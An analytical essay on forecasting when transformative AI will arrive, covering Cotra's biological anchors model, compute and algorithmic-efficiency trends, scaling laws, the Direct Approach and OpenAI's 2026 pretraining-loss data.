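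Good evidence sometimes misleads, so a wrong revision isn't necessarily an overreaction. Repeated errors in the same direction are a better clue, and here they point to underreaction. Forecasters underestimated benchmark progress in the 2022 tournament and again in Todd's comparison. They may have given too little weight to the long-run trend and too much to the latest few models, which would fit the experiments in which people underreacted to strong signals and overreacted to weak ones. But Todd scored forecasts of what AI would be able to do by now, and someone can get those wrong and still be right about when transformative AI arrives.

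FutureSearch's author described a more direct symptom: he felt he could predict which way he would update, which he wrote that good Bayesians shouldn't be able to do. If he meant his probability of arrival by a given year, he should have changed it immediately. But he may have been consistent if he meant his median arrival date, since a median can move predictably.

### Earlier dates and agreement

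Sarma and colleagues report that surveys, prediction platforms and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and argue that this consistency strengthens the signal. They call the change "compression", but the figures they give for it show only that medians have shifted, not that the estimates have converged. They also say that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

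Forecasts have moved earlier since 2020, but they don't suggest much agreement. Around 2020, the central estimates were about 2070 on Metaculus, 2060 among surveyed researchers and 2050 in the biological anchors forecast. By early 2026, they were 2033 on Metaculus, 2047 in the latest survey and around 2030 in updated versions of the biological anchors model. The gap between the earliest and latest estimates fell only from 20 years to 17. The longest remaining wait was less than twice the shortest in 2020, but about five times the shortest in 2026. These comparisons are rough because the forecasts have different targets and the latest survey dates from 2023.

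Newer forecasts are at least as far apart. Lee (2026), in the Korean-language analysis *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, with the LEAP panel. Benaich predicts AGI in 2027, while the panel's median is 2050. Lee's main complaint is that Benaich doesn't define AGI, so nobody will be able to grade the prediction next year. Without a definition, it is also unclear how much of the 23-year gap is real disagreement.

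The methods are less independent than Sarma and colleagues imply, because survey respondents and Metaculus users can read the same model-based forecasts. The report by Sarma and colleagues also needs checking against its sources. Language models did the main drafting, and human researchers directed, checked and revised the text. The human reviewers found that the drafts sometimes confused distinct concepts, and at least one such error seems to remain. The report's description of the 69-year gap in the survey by Grace and colleagues uses the weaker definition of HLMI from Müller and Bostrom's survey, although the report's summary uses the correct one.

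### Ord's case for broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that if experts still disagree after years of seeing the same evidence, someone deciding what to believe should take all their views seriously rather than choose between them. A narrow forecast implies that informed people who disagree with it have little chance of being right. Ord thinks this is unreasonable, because an expert's peers see things more clearly about half the time. These experts also come from different fields, and no single person is well placed to judge all their evidence and rules of thumb.

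Ord adds that the experts' forecasts are already wide. Every forecast in Epoch AI's 2023 summary had an 80% range of at least 50 years. He suggests that averaging the 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil is a reasonable choice. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years away. That range is about eight times as long as the wait until his median. It would be only about three times as long if the chance of arrival were the same every year.

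He doesn't expect the uncertainty to go away until transformative AI is nearly here, so he thinks people should plan for both early and late arrival. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. A book that needs five years to have an effect therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

One objection is that Ord's target combines separate events. His examples of transformative AI are a system that could take over the world if its aims were wrong, one that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and one that has doubled the rate of technological progress. These could happen many years apart, and each is hard to date. His forecast may therefore be wide partly because he hasn't settled on one event. Two people who knew exactly when all three would happen could still give different dates for "transformative AI".

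Ord replied that he wants to know how long people have to prepare, and that no precise test captures this. If he forecast when 99% of remote jobs would be replaced, he would still have to work out how that date relates to the dangers he cares about, and the answer might depend on a few jobs that the law reserves for humans. This is a reasonable defence of using a vague target for planning, but it also means that his 97-year range doesn't measure how little anyone knows about AI progress.

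People who accept that forecasts should be wide can still disagree about how far to defer to others. Some forecasters who adjust towards their peers prefer to publish something closer to their unadjusted view, so that the next person doesn't count the same opinions twice. If everyone published their adjusted forecasts, the medians would move closer together. By Ord's reasoning, the smaller disagreement would seem to justify a narrower range, even though nobody had learned anything about AI.

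## Compute data and the biological anchors forecast

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model calculates an arrival date for transformative AI rather than relying on people's direct forecasts, although several of its inputs are also judgements. The date depends on how many arithmetic operations it takes to train a transformative model and how quickly the number that developers can afford is growing. Researchers can measure that growth as it happens, but they can't measure the training requirement until someone has trained such a model.

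### The required computation

Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, then asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Forecasting TAI with biological anchors”* describes her six answers, which she called anchors. All six assume the training methods of 2020.

| Anchor | What training has to match | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
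| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-like network with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A brain's processing power, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-like network with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-like network with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
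| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

The evolution anchor assumes that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra raised the direct estimate because engineered products are usually less efficient than natural ones. A lower figure would also have implied a good chance that a system on the scale of AlphaStar, a video game AI, would already be transformative.

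The three horizon anchors differ in how much experience a network needs before it's clear whether a small change has made it better or worse. A program that predicts the next word finds out almost at once, but one that plans a long research project might need months. The calculation is

training operations = operations per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points

where a second of experience is the amount of data a person takes in during one second. Moving from one horizon class to the next multiplies the median requirement by about 300. Cotra considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty.

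The medians in the table have a weighted standard deviation of 3.1 powers of ten. This figure leaves out the uncertainty within each anchor, which is also large. Epoch AI puts the low end of the lifetime anchor at 10²⁴ operations and the high end of the evolution anchor at 10⁵².

### What a developer can afford

Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the operations needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor. She expected the price of an operation to halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen roughly a millionfold. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP, having grown faster between 2020 and 2025.

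Multiplying these trends gives effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. With an algorithmic halving time of 2.5 years, her post-2025 rates imply that effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.39 powers of ten. The model's probability that the required compute is affordable by a given year is the share of the requirement distribution that developers could pay for by then.

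A rough version of the calculation starts with GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, which took about 10²³ operations to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* The medium-horizon anchor is 11.5 powers of ten higher. The retrospective reports that Cotra expected 3.6-fold growth a year, a figure that presumably includes the fast early rise in spending. Five years at that rate cover 2.8 powers of ten, and the other 8.7 take 22 years at the slower rate, which gives 2047. The full model's median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

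The biological anchors forecast estimates when the computation to train transformative AI will be affordable, which is only a proxy for when transformative AI will arrive. Cotra expected the forecast to overstate the chance of arrival within a few years, because data, testing or regulation could cause delays even if the computation was affordable. She expected it to understate the chance over many decades, because researchers would probably have found another way to build transformative AI by then.

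### The 2022 revision

Cotra's 2022 forecast gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Most of her reasons in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* concerned how much compute training would require. The most important was that she had lowered the bar for transformative AI to automating AI research. She had also assumed that a transformative model would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which would take long-horizon training. By 2022 she doubted that it would need this ability, so short horizons seemed more plausible. She added an anchor for language models scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, with hardly any allowance for longer horizons.

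On affordability, she expected profitable AI products to attract more investment in chip and algorithm research than her simple trend lines allowed for. She also corrected her estimate of computation per dollar in 2020, which had been too low by a factor of nearly ten.

That correction was the main piece of compute data in the revision, and she listed it last in a rough order of importance. A factor of ten in compute corresponds to about two and a half years at the growth rate she assumed after 2025. Her median moved by ten years, so most of the change must have come from other sources, largely new opinions about a requirement that nobody had observed.

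### Superforecasters' inputs in Cotra's model

The Forecasting Research Institute used superforecasters' median forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for some of the inputs to Cotra's model and left her distribution for the required compute unchanged. This was close to a natural experiment. Hadshar gives the results.

| Enough compute affordable by | Cotra's inputs | With superforecasters' inputs |
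|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 3% |
| 2050 | 47% | 20% |
| 2100 | 78% | 61% |
| Median year | 2052 | About 2080 |

Both versions have the same compute requirement, so they differ only in how fast affordable compute grows. Effective compute would reach the medium-horizon anchor, 11.5 powers of ten above GPT-3, in 2080 instead of 2052 if it grew about half as fast, measured in powers of ten a year.

Hadshar warns against reading the second column as the superforecasters' own view, because the model has many other inputs that they never forecast. Their direct answers support the warning. With their inputs, the model gives a 35% chance that enough compute will be affordable by 2070, but their median probability of a year with more than 15% economic growth by then was only 3.8%. Most of them apparently doubted that Cotra's quantity of compute would be enough to cause such growth.

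Several of the affordability inputs now have five years of data. Astral Codex Ten reports John Crox's 2025 comparison, which uses Epoch AI's figures. The second row combines spending, hardware prices and the length of training runs. Cotra's figure in that row is her total divided by her rate of algorithmic progress.

| Yearly growth, 2020 to 2025 | Cotra's forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
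| Training compute | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Cotra was close on spending and hardware prices, so she roughly predicted the boom in data centres. She didn't account for developers training models for longer, but about three-quarters of the error, measured in powers of ten, came from her estimate of algorithmic efficiency.

Taken together, her inputs still did better than the superforecasters'. Actual growth was faster than she expected, and their inputs implied slower growth than hers, since they put the model's median nearly 30 years later. This comparison covers only the first few years of forecasts that run to 2100, and it doesn't show that she did better on every input.

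Cotra underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. She relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The number fell 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to between two and three years because researchers had been optimising directly for a narrow test, which nobody could do for a transformative task. Even the unadjusted rate, about 1.7-fold a year, would have been too slow. Astral Codex Ten's explanation is that researchers had already found the simple improvements for an easy task like matching AlexNet, while there was much more room to improve at the frontier. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of the forecast.

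Correcting the growth rates makes the forecast much earlier. In 2023, Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's version and got 2030. The rough calculation gives nearly the same answer, because an increase of 11.5 powers of ten takes 11 years at 10.7-fold growth a year.

### How far growth data can narrow the range

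Suppose a forecaster estimates that transformative AI requires six powers of ten more effective compute than today's, with a standard deviation of three. The forecaster also expects effective compute to grow by half a power of ten a year, give or take 10%, or 0.05. This is about the rate Cotra expected until 2025. The expected wait is roughly 6 ÷ 0.5, or 12 years.

Compute grows by a power of ten every two years, so a standard deviation of three powers of ten in the requirement contributes 3 × 2 = 6 years to the standard deviation of the arrival date. A 10% error in the growth rate changes a 12-year wait by about 10%, so growth contributes about 1.2 years. If the two errors are independent, the squares of these contributions add.

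| What the forecaster learns | From the requirement | From growth | Total standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 6 years | 1.2 years | 6.1 years |
| The exact growth rate | 6 years | 0 | 6.0 years |
| The exact requirement | 0 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |

Perfect growth data would reduce the standard deviation by about six weeks. Knowing the requirement would remove four-fifths of it.

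The example assumes that the forecaster knows the growth rate fairly well. Cotra's error was much larger than a tenth, since effective compute grew by one order of magnitude a year instead of half of one. A forecaster in 2020 who recognised the risk of such an error might have given the growth rate a standard deviation of 40%. Growth would then have contributed roughly 4.8 years of uncertainty and the total would have been 7.7 years, so perfect data would have removed 1.7 years.

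Cotra's published range could not narrow in that way, because her model treated important rates as single known values. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, had criticised the model for this and said it was probably overconfident as a result. The growth data later moved the forecast by about two decades but removed none of the uncertainty the model had included.

They did shorten the range in years. If growth in the example turns out to be tenfold a year, the wait falls from 12 years to six, and the requirement's contribution to the standard deviation falls from six years to three, which is still half the wait.

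### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

The growth rate is less certain than the observed figures above suggest, because developers can count operations but have to infer efficiency by comparing models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the compute needed to reach the same capability.

Ho and colleagues (2024) found that this compute fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, counting only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues put many tests on a common scale so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They estimated a faster decline, about sixfold a year, which they considered broadly consistent with earlier work.

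MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates progress of between 16-fold and 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. The estimate includes the later stages of training and measures how little compute developers need to match a capability that someone else has already reached. One reply objected that the result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models would look very efficient next to those, even if the best methods had improved at the usual pace. The objection seems right if the question is when the frontier will reach a threshold. Catch-up rates are more useful for estimating how soon other developers will follow.

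These differences affect the forecast dates considerably. If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, compute and efficiency together gain six powers of ten in 5.8 years if efficiency grows threefold a year, 4.5 years if it grows sixfold and 2.6 years if it grows 60-fold.

Algorithmic efficiency may also have no single rate of improvement. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. If many methods work like this, some of the measured progress in algorithms happens only because developers are also using more compute. A forecaster who expects training runs to stop growing can't assume that efficiency will keep improving at the old rate.

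### Training compute as an indicator

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released figures that make training compute a weaker guide to AI progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan concluded that training compute is no longer enough to judge what a model can do, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

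If training GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations in 2020, a 2026 model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ used less than a thousand times as many, so compute grew at most 3.2-fold a year. If the 3.6-fold annual trend had continued, a 2026 model would have used more than 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the later stages of training. The word "most" means that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, and a commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, thinks they may have. Nesov had estimated 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the Claude Opus 4 models and, after the announcement, considered a figure four times lower. At 3.6-fold a year, a fourfold error equals about 13 months of growth.

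Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute the company used, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). An analyst who thinks a model took four times as many operations to train as it did will also underestimate the efficiency of its training by a factor of four, because the model's capability is the same either way. Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by efficiency, so the two errors cancel and the measured pace of progress doesn't change.

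The forecast can still change, because hardware and algorithms may progress differently in the future. Larger training runs need money, chips and electricity, while better algorithms need research. McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI does more of that research, even without a large increase in the size of training runs. If most of the gains so far came from algorithms, there is less reason to expect a slowdown once spending on compute levels off.

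In 2022, the evidence seemed to support Cotra's focus on compute. Epoch AI defended it by noting that compute had grown ten-billion-fold since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had grown only 44-fold since 2012. On those figures, algorithms accounted for about 14% of the combined growth, measured in powers of ten. At the rates observed between 2020 and 2025, they account for 46%, and with efficiency growing sixfold a year, 58%. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the share at perhaps 60% or 80%.

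Compute still matters for research. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource", and companies need it to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Doubling research compute would then speed up software progress by 37%, even if no single training run became larger. Forecasters who still want to use compute as an indicator would do better to track all the compute a company uses for research, but companies rarely publish that figure.

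### Which anchors has AI already passed?

If developers exceed an estimated compute requirement and transformative AI doesn't follow, the estimate was too low. Comparing a current model with Cotra's anchors requires converting its training compute into the equivalent under 2020 methods. For a run of 10²⁶ operations in 2026, that equivalent depends on how much efficiency has improved in six years.

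| Growth in efficiency since 2020 | Equivalent operations with 2020 methods | Anchors whose medians it exceeds | Their combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 7 × 10²⁸ | Lifetime | 5% |
| Sixfold a year | 5 × 10³⁰ | Lifetime | 5% |
| Threefold until 2023, then 60-fold | 6 × 10³² | Lifetime and short horizon | 20% |

The world economy isn't doubling every two and a half years, so transformative AI in Cotra's sense hasn't arrived. But passing these medians without it narrows the uncertainty only a little. Discarding the lifetime anchor reduces the weighted standard deviation of the medians from 3.1 powers of ten to 2.7, and discarding the short-horizon anchor too reduces it to 2.5. Even these reductions overstate the narrowing, because half of each anchor's probability is above its median.

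With threefold growth in efficiency, the average of the remaining anchors is still 6.4 powers of ten away. That is close to the gap in the worked example, after effective compute grew about a millionfold over six years.

### Are the anchors arbitrary?

Many critics doubted that the amount of computation in brains or in evolution has anything to do with how much an AI needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, shared this doubt and expected a new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. He also argued that if current methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first, so the date should be earlier than Cotra's. Astral Codex Ten points out that no such change of approach has happened. Yudkowsky was probably right to expect an earlier date, but the reason was faster progress with existing methods.

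In the 2022 revision, the Chinchilla result counted as a reason to expect transformative AI later, even though it showed developers how to train models more efficiently by using more data for a model of a given size. Cotra's forecast fixes the model's size by analogy with the brain, so more data meant more computation and a later date. This makes sense if a transformative model must be the size of a brain. If it only has to reach a certain level of performance, the same discovery should move the date earlier.

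Another dispute concerns how to combine the anchors. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* summarises a 2020 review in which David Roodman mainly criticised Cotra's "ecumenical" approach, which gives weight to many different views. He notes that when two normal distributions describe the same quantity, Bayesian reasoning combines them into one that is narrower than either and whose mean leans towards the more precise estimate, whereas a weighted average of the distributions also includes the disagreement between them. The Bayesian method would make the range much narrower, but it treats the anchors as independent measurements of one number. The lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 powers of ten apart because they assume different things about how much of evolution's work an AI developer has to repeat. Averaging the distributions seems more reasonable, and the resulting wide range fairly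 reflects uncertainty about which assumption is right.

Astral Codex Ten defends the anchors by arguing that the strange ones hardly matter, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. A model that keeps only a brain-like network with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same central date. This supports the median well but not the range. The short- and long-horizon anchors differ by a factor of 100,000, which would take about 13 years to cover at the growth rate Cotra assumed after 2025, or five years at the rate since observed.

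A more modest defence is that the anchors bound the answer even if none of them is correct. Training a single enormous model with known methods is a brute-force approach, and someone may find a cheaper one. Epoch AI therefore calls the date when such training becomes affordable a "soft upper bound" on the arrival of transformative AI. One reviewer of Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* added that people who reject her numbers can still use the framework. For instance, someone who thinks data is the main obstacle can raise the requirement and enter a forecast of how quickly developers will gather more data.

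Growth data are more useful for setting an upper bound than a central estimate. At the rates Cotra expected, ignoring her limits on how long they could last, effective compute would have reached the evolution anchor's median in about 2064. If it kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach that level in about 2038.

That second date requires another 12 powers of ten of growth, which the limits Cotra herself sets on prices, spending and algorithmic progress might prevent. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that her model mostly restates an assumption that computing will keep getting cheaper, since enough cheap computing will eventually meet any anchor's requirement. Astral Codex Ten replies that every forecast has background assumptions, and that AI seems likely to reach human level before the hardware trend ends. This is a fair answer for someone who expects transformative AI around 2030, but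 the upper bound depends on growth continuing if AI hasn't arrived by then.

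## Scaling laws

A forecaster who knows how much compute a developer can afford must still estimate how capable the resulting model will be. Scaling laws help by forecasting the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen before.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate a model's loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to "chocolate", and the loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing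 between. Researchers therefore also call the loss log-perplexity.

### Predicting the next training run

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, so each tenfold increase in one of these cuts the loss by a fixed percentage. For compute the exponent was about 0.05, which means ten times the compute reduced the loss by about 11%. Some of these trends held over more than seven powers of ten.

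A pure power law eventually predicts a loss of almost zero, which is impossible because nobody can foresee every word a writer will choose. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula with a floor to more than 400 training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of a perfect predictor. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few of them. D is the number of training tokens, and B/D^β is the extra loss from too little data. They estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. The table applies the formula to Chinchilla, the model they trained to test their results, and to a model with ten times the parameters and data.

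| | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Larger model | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the larger model needs 100 times as much compute. The avoidable part of the loss falls by about half, from 0.25 to 0.12.

The earlier fit had misled developers about how to divide additional compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of it on larger models, while Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should grow about equally. DeepMind's Gopher had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but was trained on about a fifth of the data, with a similar compute budget. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, and Chinchilla did outperform it.

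OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss before training finished, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A developer could therefore forecast the resulting loss within a narrow range before starting an expensive training run. Sarma and colleagues cite this kind of regularity when they count scaling laws among the inputs that help predict AI progress.

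A scaling law's narrow forecast holds only while the developer keeps the same methods and similar data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At their largest scale, better data had reduced the compute needed for a given test performance 12-fold, and better models 3.7-fold. A scaling law fitted in 2019 would not have accounted for either improvement.

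Extrapolating much further is also less reliable than the original paper implied. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from a published chart and estimated a loss floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69. They calculated that confidence intervals as narrow as the published ones would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but the original team had probably done fewer than 500. For the larger model in the table, the new fit gives a loss of 1.89 instead of 1.81. This difference matters a great deal for estimating when the loss will get close to the floor.

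### The Direct Approach

None of these formulas gives a date for transformative AI, because nobody knows what loss a transformative model would have. Human skill at guessing the next word doesn't provide a threshold, since even small language models are better at it than people.

The main attempt to link a model's loss to transformative capability is the Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI published in 2023. They imagined a judge who reads a passage and decides whether a person or a model wrote it. The closer the model's loss is to its lowest possible value, the more text the judge needs to tell. If a model could write something as long as a scientific paper that the judge couldn't distinguish from human writing, it could presumably do the intellectual work behind such a paper, and automating science would be transformative.

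The conversion from loss to length uses the likelihood ratio. Each token of human text gives a perfect judge, on average, L − E units of evidence that a person wrote it, measured as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Going from even odds to 90% confidence takes ln 9, or 2.2 units. Human judges don't notice everything, so they need more text by some factor s:

tokens needed = s × 2.2 ÷ (L − E)

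For Chinchilla, L − E is 0.25, so a perfect judge would need about nine tokens. A judge with s = 100 would need about 900, a page or two. To get a compute requirement, the forecaster chooses a length, solves for the loss, and then uses the scaling law to find the compute needed to reach it.

Barnett and Besiroglu treat the result as an upper bound. A model could be an excellent scientist even if its writing is immediately recognizable as a machine's, and developers might find a cheaper way to build such a model than imitating human text.

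The bound depends heavily on the judge. In the fit by Hoffmann and colleagues, ten times the compute removes only about 30% of the avoidable loss. For the judge to need ten times as much text, the avoidable loss must fall tenfold, which therefore takes about three million times the compute. The table shows the number of operations required before a judge would need 10,000 tokens, about the length of a scientific paper.

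| Text a human judge needs, compared with a perfect judge | Original fit | 2024 fit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times as much | 3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10²⁸ |
| 10 times as much | 10³⁷ | 10³⁴ |

Even with the length of the passage fixed, these figures range from roughly the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor to the median of her long-horizon anchor. Barnett and Besiroglu's method replaces the analogy with the brain with a quantity that researchers could in principle measure, but the threshold remains about as uncertain as before. The choice between two fits to the same experiments changes the result by a factor of about 100 in one row and nearly 1,000 in the other.

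There may not be enough text, either. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens. A training run at the lowest figure in the table would use all of it, and the run of 3 × 10³⁰ operations would need about 50 times as much. Developers can have AI generate more text, but a scaling law for human writing may not apply to it.

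Another objection is that the method could fail even as an upper bound. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens in a scientific paper are easy to predict. A model might predict nearly every token correctly and still go wrong in the few places where the author had an original idea. Papers also report experiments, and a model that can invent results a judge can't tell from real ones may still be unable to discover anything. Using experts as judges, or much longer passages, would partly answer this objection but make the compute requirement far higher.

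### The break of 2026

Until recently, outsiders couldn't see how the loss of leading models was changing. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

OpenAI measures loss on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of training, so its numbers aren't comparable with Hoffmann's. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Perplexity, the equivalent number of equally likely next tokens, was about 2.5 for GPT-4 and about 2.1 for the later model.

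In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a ratio between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

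Scaling laws suggest the opposite. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the avoidable loss shrinks by the same percentage every year, so it falls by a smaller amount each time. But the break doesn't show that the scaling laws failed, because they relate loss to a model's size, data and compute, while OpenAI's chart plots loss against the date. The loss could have dropped quickly because the company suddenly used much more compute, better data or better methods. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate these explanations.

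One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that the company is widely believed to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. On this account, two years of ordinary progress arrived at once, along with compute the company hadn't been able to use well before. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks it should be the default explanation unless another is shown to be better.

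Anthropic's loss gives some support to the catch-up explanation. It also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports METR's view that this may be partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat while Anthropic's had kept falling. A catch-up should be sharpest at the company that had stalled, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss started falling faster at all.

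The measurements may be misleading. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and has pointed out that newer models train more heavily on code. The post's author doubts that this explains the break, though OpenAI admits that its test dataset is small. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the loss of 19 publicly downloadable models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text. The three results were strongly correlated, which suggests that testing on code doesn't seriously distort the measurements, at least for those models.

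A break like this can make a forecast both earlier and less certain. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Suppose a forecaster is estimating how long OpenAI will take to lower its loss from 0.76 to 0.69. At the old rate, it would take 3.2 years. If she thinks that rate is accurate to within 10%, her standard deviation is about four months. At the new rate, it would take five and a half months. If she now thinks the two rates are equally likely to apply, her mean falls to 1.8 years, but her standard deviation rises to 1.4 years, more than four times what it was.

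Her original range was too narrow because it accounted for error in measuring the old rate but not for the chance that the rate would change. A good fit to past data couldn't have shown this, since the data came from before the change.

If OpenAI was only catching up, an average over the whole period may be a better guide than either rate. The fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 took about three and a half years, which averages roughly 0.043 a year and implies a wait of about 20 months. The next few models should help decide between the explanations, because a catch-up should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog. Pachocki thinks the fall could continue for a different reason. He considers it conceivable that pretraining will see a burst of fundamental advances as soon as 2027, like the recent one in mathematics. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that he expects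 AI to contribute to them.

Even a perfect forecast of when the loss will reach 0.69 wouldn't establish when transformative AI will arrive. Pachocki's window is a judgement about which abilities will appear, and his phrase doesn't refer to economic growth or any other agreed test. As Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked when the chart came out, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

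### Better models with the same loss

Pretraining loss was a better guide to what a model could do when most of its ability came from pretraining. Developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Reasoning models also write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Pretraining loss captures neither, because it measures how well the model predicts the next token before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan still finds it useful for forecasting how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining.

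GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability, and Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and from reasoning.

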